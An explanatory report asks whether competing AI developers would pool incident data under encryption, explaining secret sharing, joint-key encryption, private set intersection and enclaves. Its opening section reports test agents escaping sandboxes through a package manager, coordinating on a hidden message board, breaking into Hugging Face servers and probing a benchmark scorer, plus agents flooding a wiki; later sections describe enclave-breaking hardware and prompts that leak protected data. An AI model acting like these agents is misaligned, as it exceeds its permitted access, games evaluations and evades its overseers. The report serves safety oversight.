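# Encrypted and differentially private pooling of AI incident data by competing developers: would firms take part?

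## What AI developers share about incidents now, and the case for encrypted pooling

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), most of which come from cryptography and statistics, let several parties analyse data while limiting what any of them learns beyond the intended result. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has records of occasions when its own systems did harm or came close to it. Combined, these records could reveal a danger that no company can detect from its own records alone. But a company that hands its records over also informs its competitors, and possibly regulators, plaintiffs and attackers. PETs offer a way to combine the records without handing them over, and the question is whether frontier developers would then take part.

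### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents, language models that can run code and use other software, were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each require an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden string as proof. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. One service, JFrog's package manager Artifactory, linked the sandboxes to the outside by downloading software for them. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and make it send requests to the internet on their behalf. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Two days later, agents had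 administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

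Two months earlier, on May 12, an agent in a training run had left the first note in Artifactory. On May 26 an agent reached the internet through Artifactory. A team inside OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face compromise on July 20. The company disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

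In those eight weeks, a rival developer would first have wanted to know whether its own agents were doing the same. This was a real possibility. On July 31 Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and that one attack had spread to a real cybersecurity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). METR notes that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. The rival would also have wanted to know whether its package manager had the same vulnerability, and what in the training had led to the behaviour.

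OpenAI's eventual answers were specific enough to act on. Unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run, and OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had not switched on its existing monitors of models' written reasoning for these evaluations. They would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A competitor that had this information in June could have checked its own monitors that day.

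What OpenAI would have hesitated to share is less clear, but the details it later withheld are a fair guide. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and put off further details of the vulnerabilities until the investigation was over. This is ordinary caution, since describing an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. The terms of METR's investigation suggest that OpenAI was also protecting commercial secrets. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some quantities and limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR reports that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where its text marks them. However, the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well the safeguards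 had worked, so rivals have only OpenAI's word on those points. Any company would also be reluctant to tell competitors about the missed signs of late May while the matter was still open.

METR's investigators write that a report of this kind might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this concern influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

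### Incidents, near misses and the flow of information

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a safety or security limit. The unintended internet access of May 26 was an incident, although it harmed nobody outside OpenAI. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. The Hugging Face attack included an exchange that, taken by itself, was a near miss. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

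Other bodies classify incidents differently. The OECD's monitor of AI events lists *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) as a "hazard" because harm was plausible but had not occurred. Under this scheme, a warning can count as a hazard even when no event has taken place. Such differences matter for pooling because if one firm counts every sandbox breach and another counts only breaches that hurt someone, their combined total is meaningless, even if it is well encrypted.

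In a joint safety evaluation, two or more developers test one another's models or combine their test results. ExploitGym shows how combining results could help. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI had a list of 198 tasks that none of its models had solved. If another developer had run the same benchmark and compared its own list of failures, the two would have had better grounds to suspect that those tasks were broken and to withdraw them.

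The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, has tried to bring order to the vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, separates three activities that people often run together:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It runs in several directions, is generally proactive and depends heavily on trust.
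- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or an order compels it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often within hours and with incomplete knowledge.

OpenAI's work with Hugging Face and the security firm CrowdStrike in July was incident response. Its public report in August was closer to information sharing, though it came after the incident. Encrypted pooling would fall under information sharing, and the Forum's scheme also places most near misses there. The Forum argues that a reporting duty broad enough to cover every anomaly would obscure the serious cases and discourage voluntary warnings. It also argues that firms will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members are among the companies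 that such duties would bind, so its preference for voluntary channels is unsurprising. Its second argument is still persuasive, because any cautious legal department would limit sharing in that situation.

### Counts, matches and narratives

"Incident data" covers very different kinds of material, and an arrangement that suits one kind may be useless for another. The table divides it into three kinds, each with a question that a rival could have asked OpenAI in June 2026.

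| Kind of data | What it tells | A question from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | How often something happens | In what share of test runs did an agent reach the internet without permission? |
| Matches | Whether two firms face the same attacker, flaw or jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) | Have agents at both firms exploited the same hole in Artifactory? |
| Narratives | What happened and why | How did agents in separate sandboxes come to work together, and what in their training prepared it? |

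A count is compact and reveals little about how a company works, though a high count may embarrass the company. But a count does not help engineers fix anything. A match is more useful in practice, because a firm that learns a competitor has met the same attacker knows that the attack is not peculiar to its own set-up. Matching works only on things that both firms have already noticed and recorded in comparable form, and in June OpenAI had not yet understood what the message board meant.

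Incident narratives contain most of what another firm would need to prevent a repetition, but they also contain most of the secrets and take work to produce. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly on AI agents that read the material for them, and METR reports that those agents made errors which went unnoticed for some time. The investigators developed their interpretation by asking for more data and questioning the staff involved, and no one could have computed it from a table of incidents.

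### The channels that exist

The Forum runs the most developed channel for sharing information among frontier developers. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all of which concern safety or security. A company may therefore use a competitor's warning to improve its defences, but not to improve its products in other respects.

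The categories fit some incidents better than others. Vulnerabilities and threats concern what outsiders do to a model, and capabilities concern what a model could do. An agent that quietly breaks out of its sandbox during a test would fit only under model autonomy, if anywhere. In its August account, OpenAI names several parties it dealt with during the affair, including Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike and METR, but does not mention the Forum.

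*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives numbers or describes any cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use unclear, and the later updates do little to clarify them. The institute also found no public evidence that xAI, a frontier developer outside the Forum, systematically shared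 such information with other firms.

The arrangement is still a pilot among the six members. The Forum intends to bring in other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. The latest entry on the Frontier Model Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, is the May 2026 brief. The Forum describes a "legal and technical architecture" that protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law, but it names no privacy-enhancing technology. The technical part could in principle include one. Recipients need to read the material that members are known to exchange, such as jailbreak collections.

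A second channel emerged in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology and security companies, formed on July 27, 2026. On August 4, the Linux Foundation published draft guidelines for the alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and asked for comments. Organisations would confidentially submit details of security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn affected parties and identify recurring failures among its members. This would make the alliance a trusted intermediary, an organisation that receives members' raw data and returns combined findings, bound by contract or law rather than by cryptography. Both SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describe the channel as confidential, but neither mentions encryption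 that would prevent the alliance itself from reading the reports.

More than 120 organisations had joined the alliance by the time the draft appeared. Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face were among those that led the drafting, and Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, contributed software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. The alliance was then a week old, so their absence may only mean that large companies take time to decide. It still matters, because the draft explicitly covers near misses and theirs would be among the most important.

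OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a standards body of their own. OpenAI announced in mid-September that it was working with the other two on standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information then outlined the plan in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight and would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that its rules would cover pre-release tests, how developers report safety incidents and the accreditation of external auditors, but that its enforcement powers are undecided. Its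 membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting.

The founders had announced no launch by early December 2026, and the published outlines of the plan do not mention any privacy-enhancing technology. A common standard for incident reports would help any later pooling scheme, encrypted or not, because it would settle what the firms count.

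Frontier developers have also given sensitive material to a trusted outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part from February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR used this material to assess the four companies as a group. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run on their own without human knowledge. The assessment drew on secrets from rival companies, which were protected by an agreement with METR.

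A good deal of sharing takes place or is planned, but there is no public documentation of a PET being used for any of it. Security specialists do not regard the problem as solved either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a field-wide agenda from July 2026, for which more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped to identify and rank the most urgent work. It ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and describes the task as to "build dedicated, trusted systems" for it. It ranks fourth in importance the use of secure hardware to protect model weights, code and data while a computer is working on them, a technology that might also protect incident sharing.

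### The argument for encrypted pooling

Five technologies come into consideration.

- Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a cryptographic protocol by which parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the output.
- Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while the data stays encrypted.
- Private set intersection shows two parties which entries their lists have in common and nothing else about the lists.
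- A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs approved code on data the machine's owner cannot read, and that can prove which code it ran.
- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's, record's or firm's data can change a published result, and it works by adding random noise.

The case that such tools would bring competing developers to pool their incident data rests on four premises:

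1. Firms withhold incident data because revealing it is costly to them.
2. PETs remove that cost.
3. The combined result is worth more to each firm than the effort of taking part.
4. No other barrier is decisive.

If all four premises are true, developers who are offered a working system should use it. The argument depends on all four, but a premise may hold for counts and fail for narratives, so the answer may differ among the three kinds of data.

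Some recent events support the first premise. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In both this case and the Hugging Face case, OpenAI spoke publicly only after someone else had. The Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

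The drawbacks of disclosure are not the only possible explanation for silence. OpenAI said after the wiki affair that it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures. The European code of practice that it had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, neither of which clearly covers a wiki full of agents' posts. Without a rule, a company may stay silent because nobody is responsible for disclosing. (OpenAI has since published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports, according to a later headline on SecurityWeek's site.) The signs of late May are a bigger problem for the premise, because the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board and so could not have decided to conceal it. If an encrypted pool had existed in June, OpenAI might well have contributed nothing on the subject, in good faith.

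The second premise is open to the objection that sharing carries several kinds of risk. Encryption can keep competitors from reading a record, which directly addresses the fear of competitive disadvantage. It does less about penalties and liability, which arise from the event and from the company's own files, and those files exist whether or not an encrypted copy goes into a pool. Someone also has to receive the pool's output, and with six members or fewer, each may be able to infer a good deal about the others from a total.

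The third premise, that the result repays the effort, depends on what the pooling produces. The Forum's members report improvements from material that they could open and study. If six companies computed their combined rate of sandbox escapes, each could see whether it was doing better or worse than its peers. That may persuade a board to spend money on monitoring, but it would not show an engineer which flaw to fix. Finding matches between companies' records would come closer to doing so. Two developers that compared lists of flaws their agents had exploited, or of benchmark tasks that no model had solved, could have learned something useful before July. But each must first keep such lists, in the same format and with the same care, and a firm that keeps poor ones still benefits from its partners' diligence.

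The fourth premise, that the remaining obstacles are technical, is the broadest and perhaps the easiest to overlook, because technical proposals tend to take it for granted. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and on who may join. They would need confidence that antitrust law permits the exchange. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. Developers would also have to prefer encryption to their current arrangements, in which four of them have shown METR their strongest internal models without it.

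## How firms can compute on combined records without revealing them

When companies pool records in the ordinary way, someone holds all of them in readable form. Input privacy makes this unnecessary. In its handbook on privacy-preserving computation, the UN (2023) distinguishes input parties, which supply data; computing parties, which process it; and result parties, which receive the answer. A system provides input privacy if the computing parties can neither see nor derive any input or intermediate value. Limiting what the result parties can infer from the answer is a separate problem, called output privacy, and requires other tools.

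One organisation can play several of these roles. In a pool of frontier developers, each firm would supply data and receive results, and it might also run one of the computers. A firm that did so would have a motive and an opportunity to look at its rivals' records.

### A worked sum

Suppose three firms had 12, 7 and 30 incidents last year and want to know only the total. They agree to work modulo 101, which means they count from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0, so 108 becomes 7. The modulus has to be larger than any total they could reach.

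Each firm splits its count into three shares. Firm A, whose count is 12, draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, here 45 and 80. It then chooses 89 as the last share so that the three add up to 12 modulo 101 (45 + 80 + 89 = 214, which leaves 12 when divided by 101). Firms B and C do the same with their counts. Every firm then sends one share to each of three computers.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
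|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| Firm B | 60 | 22 | 26 | 7 |
| Firm C | 17 | 70 | 44 | 30 |
| Total modulo 101 | 21 | 71 | 58 | 49 |

Each computer adds up its own column and announces only the total. The three totals add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101, the same as 12 + 7 + 30. The method works because adding the rows first gives the same result as adding the columns first.

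Computer 2 learns nothing about Firm A's count from its share of 80, because Firm A drew that number at random and would have been just as likely to draw it with a count of 0 or 100. Even two shares reveal nothing about the count. The shares 45 and 80 add up to 24 modulo 101, but the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100. If it is 89, the count is 12, and if it is 26, the count is 50. Every count from 0 to 100 fits exactly one missing share, so the two known shares give no reason to favor one count over another. More computing power would not help an attacker, because those two shares contain no information about the count.

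To obtain a rate, such as sandbox escapes per thousand test runs, the firms can add up their test runs in the same way and divide one total by the other. *Conclave* (Volgushev, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) explains that computers can add shares without communicating but have to exchange messages to multiply. This is because the product of two secret numbers includes terms that combine a share on one computer with a share on another. Comparisons and rankings require many such multiplications, so telling a firm whether it is above the median takes far more traffic than telling it the total.

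### Collusion and cheating

A secure multiparty computation protocol is secure only against a specified kind of adversary. A passive adversary follows the protocol's rules but tries, possibly together with others, to learn what it can from the messages it sees. An active adversary also breaks the rules.

Suppose each firm runs one of the three computers, and Firms B and C secretly combine what they know. They hold two of Firm A's shares, 80 and 89. They also know which shares they sent to Firm A's computer, 60 and 17, so they can subtract these from its announced total of 21 to recover Firm A's third share, 45. From all three shares they can work out Firm A's count of 12. They could have found the same count without the shares by subtracting their own counts, 7 and 30, from the published total of 49, and no protocol can hide what firms can work out from the result.

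Collusion among the computers' operators matters more when many firms send shares to a few machines. If six developers used three computers, the three operators together could read every developer's count, while any two of them would learn nothing from the shares alone. For computations that include multiplication, Volgushev and colleagues distinguish two families of protocols. One needs no unproven mathematical assumptions but requires an honest majority, so among six parties it can withstand at most two colluders. The other relies on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, needs only one honest party and generally runs more slowly. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues proposed such protocols for organisations that want to pool data on cyberattacks, and they too promise privacy only if the number of colluding members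 stays within a limit.

A firm can also spoil the result by cheating. If Firm B's computer announces 81 instead of 71, the others arrive at 59 incidents, and only Firm B, which knows it added 10, can work out the correct total. A passively secure protocol would not detect this. Actively secure protocols typically attach a code to each share that no party can forge alone, and the computation stops if a code does not match. According to Volgushev and colleagues, protecting against active adversaries adds at least seven times as much overhead as protecting against passive ones. That difference is large for a database of millions of records, but a few dozen incident counts take little computation either way, and competitors have good reason to insist on the stronger protection.

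### Homomorphic encryption with a jointly held key

Secret sharing needs several computers that stay in contact. With homomorphic encryption, one computer can collect encrypted counts and add them up without decrypting them. In the basic form, one party encrypts its own data, another computes on it, and only the first can decrypt the result. This does not suit a pool of rivals, because whoever held the key could read everyone's count. The firms therefore have to create a key together, so that none of them holds all of it.

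The classic ElGamal encryption scheme shows how firms can compute on combined records without revealing them. It uses a public number g and multiplication modulo a very large prime. Raising g to a secret power is easy, but recovering the power from the result is infeasible if the power is large.

1. Firms A, B and C each choose a large secret number, a, b and c, and publish gᵃ, gᵇ and gᶜ. The product of these, h = gᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ, is their joint public key. Nobody knows a + b + c.
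2. To encrypt its count m, a firm picks a fresh random number r and publishes two values, gʳ and gᵐ × hʳ. The factor hʳ hides the count.
3. The collecting computer multiplies all the first values together and all the second values together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so it obtains gᴿ and g⁴⁹ × hᴿ, where R is the sum of the three random numbers.
4. Each firm raises gᴿ to its own secret power and publishes the result. Multiplied together, the three results give hᴿ. Dividing by hᴿ leaves g⁴⁹.
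5. Because the total is small, anyone can try g¹, g², g³ and so on until the value fits. The answer is 49.

Two colluding firms cannot decrypt the third firm's count without its help, but any firm can also block the result for everyone by refusing to take part in step 4. Some variants need only a subset of the key-holders, such as four of six, but any four could then also decrypt a single firm's entry.

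This scheme can only add encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply them, which in principle allows any computation, but it needs much more computing power. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) write in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, whereas multiparty computation requires less computation but more messages. Either method would work for a yearly total of incidents.

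### Private set intersection

Two developers that ban accounts for misuse may want to know whether they have banned the same people. The obvious shortcut is to hash the phone numbers on their lists, swap the results and look for strings that occur in both. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards.

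The recipient can recover hashed phone numbers without reversing the function, by hashing every possible number and looking for matches on the other firm's list. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes per second with common hash functions, so this takes seconds. Email addresses are harder to enumerate, but leaked collections of them are easy to find. Mixing a secret word into each hash keeps outsiders from doing this, but it doesn't protect the two firms from each other, because both must know the word for their hashes to match.

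Private set intersection gives each firm a secret that it never shares. One common method uses powers again:

1. Firm A hashes each identifier to a number x, raises it to its secret power a and sends xᵃ to Firm B.
2. Firm B raises each value to its own secret power b and returns xᵃᵇ in the same order.
3. Firm B also sends its own list in the form yᵇ, and Firm A raises each entry to the power a.
4. The order of the powers makes no difference, so the results are equal wherever both firms have the same identifier.

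In a toy example with arithmetic modulo 23, an account on both lists hashes to 2, a is 3 and b is 5. Firm A sends 2³ = 8, and Firm B raises it to the power b to get 8⁵ = 16. Firm B sends 2⁵ = 9, and Firm A raises it to the power a to get 9³ = 16, the same value. With numbers of realistic size, Firm B cannot test guesses against Firm A's list because it does not know a. If Firm B shuffles the values before returning them in step 2, Firm A learns only how many accounts match. Each firm can see the length of the other's list unless the other pads it with dummy entries.

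A dishonest firm can still abuse the method by padding its list with customers it would like to know about. The matches will show which of them its rival has banned. A cap on the length of lists limits this but does not rule it out.

The method also requires exact matches. Variants called private record linkage tolerate misspellings and differences in format, but they still compare database fields. Two developers can match software flaws if both use the same catalogue number, but a flaw that nobody has reported yet, like the one in Artifactory when OpenAI's agents found it, has no number to match.

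If the possible entries are known in advance, the firms can use a checklist. For example, two developers could each mark the 898 tasks in ExploitGym with 1 if none of its models has solved the task and 0 otherwise. A garbled circuit, another form of multiparty computation, could then find the tasks both marked 1. One firm converts the comparison into a network of encrypted truth tables, and the other evaluates it without seeing what the intermediate values mean. Volgushev and colleagues report that garbled circuits inflate the data 80 to 128 times, which rules out very large databases but is manageable for 898 ones and zeros.

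### Secure enclaves and attestation

Inside an enclave the processor works on readable data, but it encrypts whatever it writes to main memory. Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data.

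The firms must be able to verify what is running in the enclave before they send it anything. This check is called remote attestation.

1. The firms agree on a program, and each computes the program's hash.
2. A firm sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The processor hashes the program it has actually loaded and signs this hash, together with the random number, using a key protected by the hardware.
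4. The firm checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with its own. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one.
5. If everything fits, the firm sends its records through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

The arrangement depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can certify that a program is running in a sealed enclave when it is running on an ordinary computer where its data can be read.

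In 2025, two research teams defeated enclave protections with inexpensive hardware. Both placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked with the University of Birmingham, announced that their Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros and opened protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The device manipulates addresses to redirect requests for permitted memory to protected memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which reads the traffic between processor and memory without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted the attestation key of SGX, Intel's older type of enclave, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000.

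WireTap exploits the fact that server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same text, so a listener can gradually compile a dictionary matching encrypted text to data. In *TEE.fail*, the team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status and used it to sign forged reports. They also ran work on Nvidia graphics processors without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work's estimate, and required tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

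The manufacturers have not fixed the weakness. Intel (2025) does not promise that its memory encryption will protect against attacks with physical access, though it recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It maintained this position in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations on the same grounds. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing chips. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented another device, which runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory discard new data, so the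 processor keeps reading old values, and on Intel's TDX it can be used to forge attestation reports.

The available remedy is to check who controls the machine, since an attacker needs access to the hardware. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft from July, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's system does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about five milliseconds to the check. It does not cover attackers who can access the vouching organisation's own machines.

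This gap is a problem for a pool of AI developers because the large clouds that offer enclaves belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies are members of the Frontier Model Forum, Google through its DeepMind unit. If Anthropic and OpenAI sent their incident records to an enclave in one of these clouds, a fellow member would control the building, and a proof of ownership would only confirm this.

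A guarded building also doesn't protect against software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors without touching the hardware. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious host read and alter the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines or forge their attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets software with high privileges, which a host has by default, recover data from these virtual machines. Attackers can also target the connection to the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently diverts a client's connection to a compromised machine even though the client has verified a genuine enclave. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the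 attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

An enclave therefore protects better against outside hackers and curious employees than against a determined host. Combining tools can help, as the OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) suggests in general terms. If the firms split their counts into shares and sent each share to an enclave with a different host, a host that broke into its own enclave would find only random numbers. This works for counts and matches but is of little use for narratives, because a program needs the whole text in one place to interpret a report at reasonable speed.

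### A sealed reader for narratives

Two reports of the same failure may not share a single sentence. One firm might write that its agents coordinated through a package cache, and another that it found unexplained files in a software repository. Adding numbers or comparing identifiers will not reveal that these are the same problem. A language model might be able to match the two reports, but running one under encryption is extremely slow.

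Duddu and He (2026) collect the reported speeds in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. With multiparty computation, LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, takes about five minutes to produce one token, so a 500-token summary would take around 42 hours. Another system takes about eight minutes per token. A third method, based on homomorphic encryption, takes about ten minutes to run a much smaller model once on 128 tokens. Computing inside an enclave is less than 7% slower than unprotected computing.

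These figures are for language models and are a poor guide to simpler tasks. The UN handbook warned that privacy-preserving computation was costly and difficult to program, and in 2019 Volgushev and colleagues found that existing systems coped with only a few thousand records. Both assessments are now out of date, but even a limit of a few thousand records would be enough for the incident counts of six companies. Cost is a serious obstacle only for narratives, where it gives developers a reason to use enclaves.

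In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (January 2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed that a language model in a sealed environment could replace a trusted third party. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The participants agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, research groups submit descriptions of their projects and learn only whether they are competing. In another, a regulator and a company let a model inspect the company's code and database and report only whether the company stores private data unsafely. AI developers could similarly submit incident reports and ask whether any two have the same cause.

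The proposal requires a competent and trustworthy model that retains nothing from one use to the next, with fixed, verifiable rules governing what goes in and out. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that these requirements were only partly achievable, and that the guarantees would be heuristic, unlike the proofs cryptography offers. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a graph's colouring followed the rules, a simple logical task, it was right only 35% of the time. That model dates from 2024 and its successors are much more capable, so competence is now less of a concern.

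The choice of model is a more lasting difficulty. Full attestation requires that participants can inspect the model and the code around it, which in practice favours models with published weights. But a participant with the weights can also experiment privately until it finds wording that makes the model leak information or produce wrong judgements. Some prospective members are also leading producers of language models, so they might find it hard to agree on whose model should process everyone's confidential records.

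Duddu and He built a working version in 2026. They ran three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on an Intel server with an Nvidia H100 processor, both in their protected modes. The processor signs a record linking the model, the inputs, the prompt and the output, so that participants can check what happened without seeing one another's texts. The system pads every answer to the same length, because response time could otherwise reveal something about the data.

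The tests confirmed that an enclave alone is not enough. Duddu and He sent hostile queries to three models that answered questions about a confidential document, and two of them disclosed protected details in every answer. The researchers then trained the models to resist such queries and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if it disclosed protected details. With these defences, average leakage fell to 5% of answers or less across all their tasks and types of query.

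Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible. That seems too generous for a pool of competitors, since a rival can ask many questions. The test was also easy, because it used public passages, largely from Wikipedia, and the protected details were things like names, which a standard tool could pick out beforehand. The secret in an incident report may be a training method that emerges only from several paragraphs together. The same type of model, Qwen3-8B, both screened the answers and judged whether they leaked through paraphrase, so the two checks may miss the same leaks.

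Accuracy was moderate. In the task most like comparing incident lists, where several parties learned only which categories their lists had in common, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of 1 with the defences in place. Larger models would probably do better. Speed was not a problem, as a question about a document took 10 to 12 seconds to answer, or about 40 if the answer needed rewriting. Searching a database took more computation, because the system reads every record each time to conceal which ones are relevant. Duddu and He consider this impractical above 100,000 records, far more than a collection of serious incidents would contain.

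Restricting a model's output protects records better than training it not to reveal them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however the input is worded, so limiting the number of questions also limits the leakage. But engineers would learn only whether two incidents have the same cause, not what the cause is. A free-text explanation would be more useful, but there is no comparable limit on what it could reveal.

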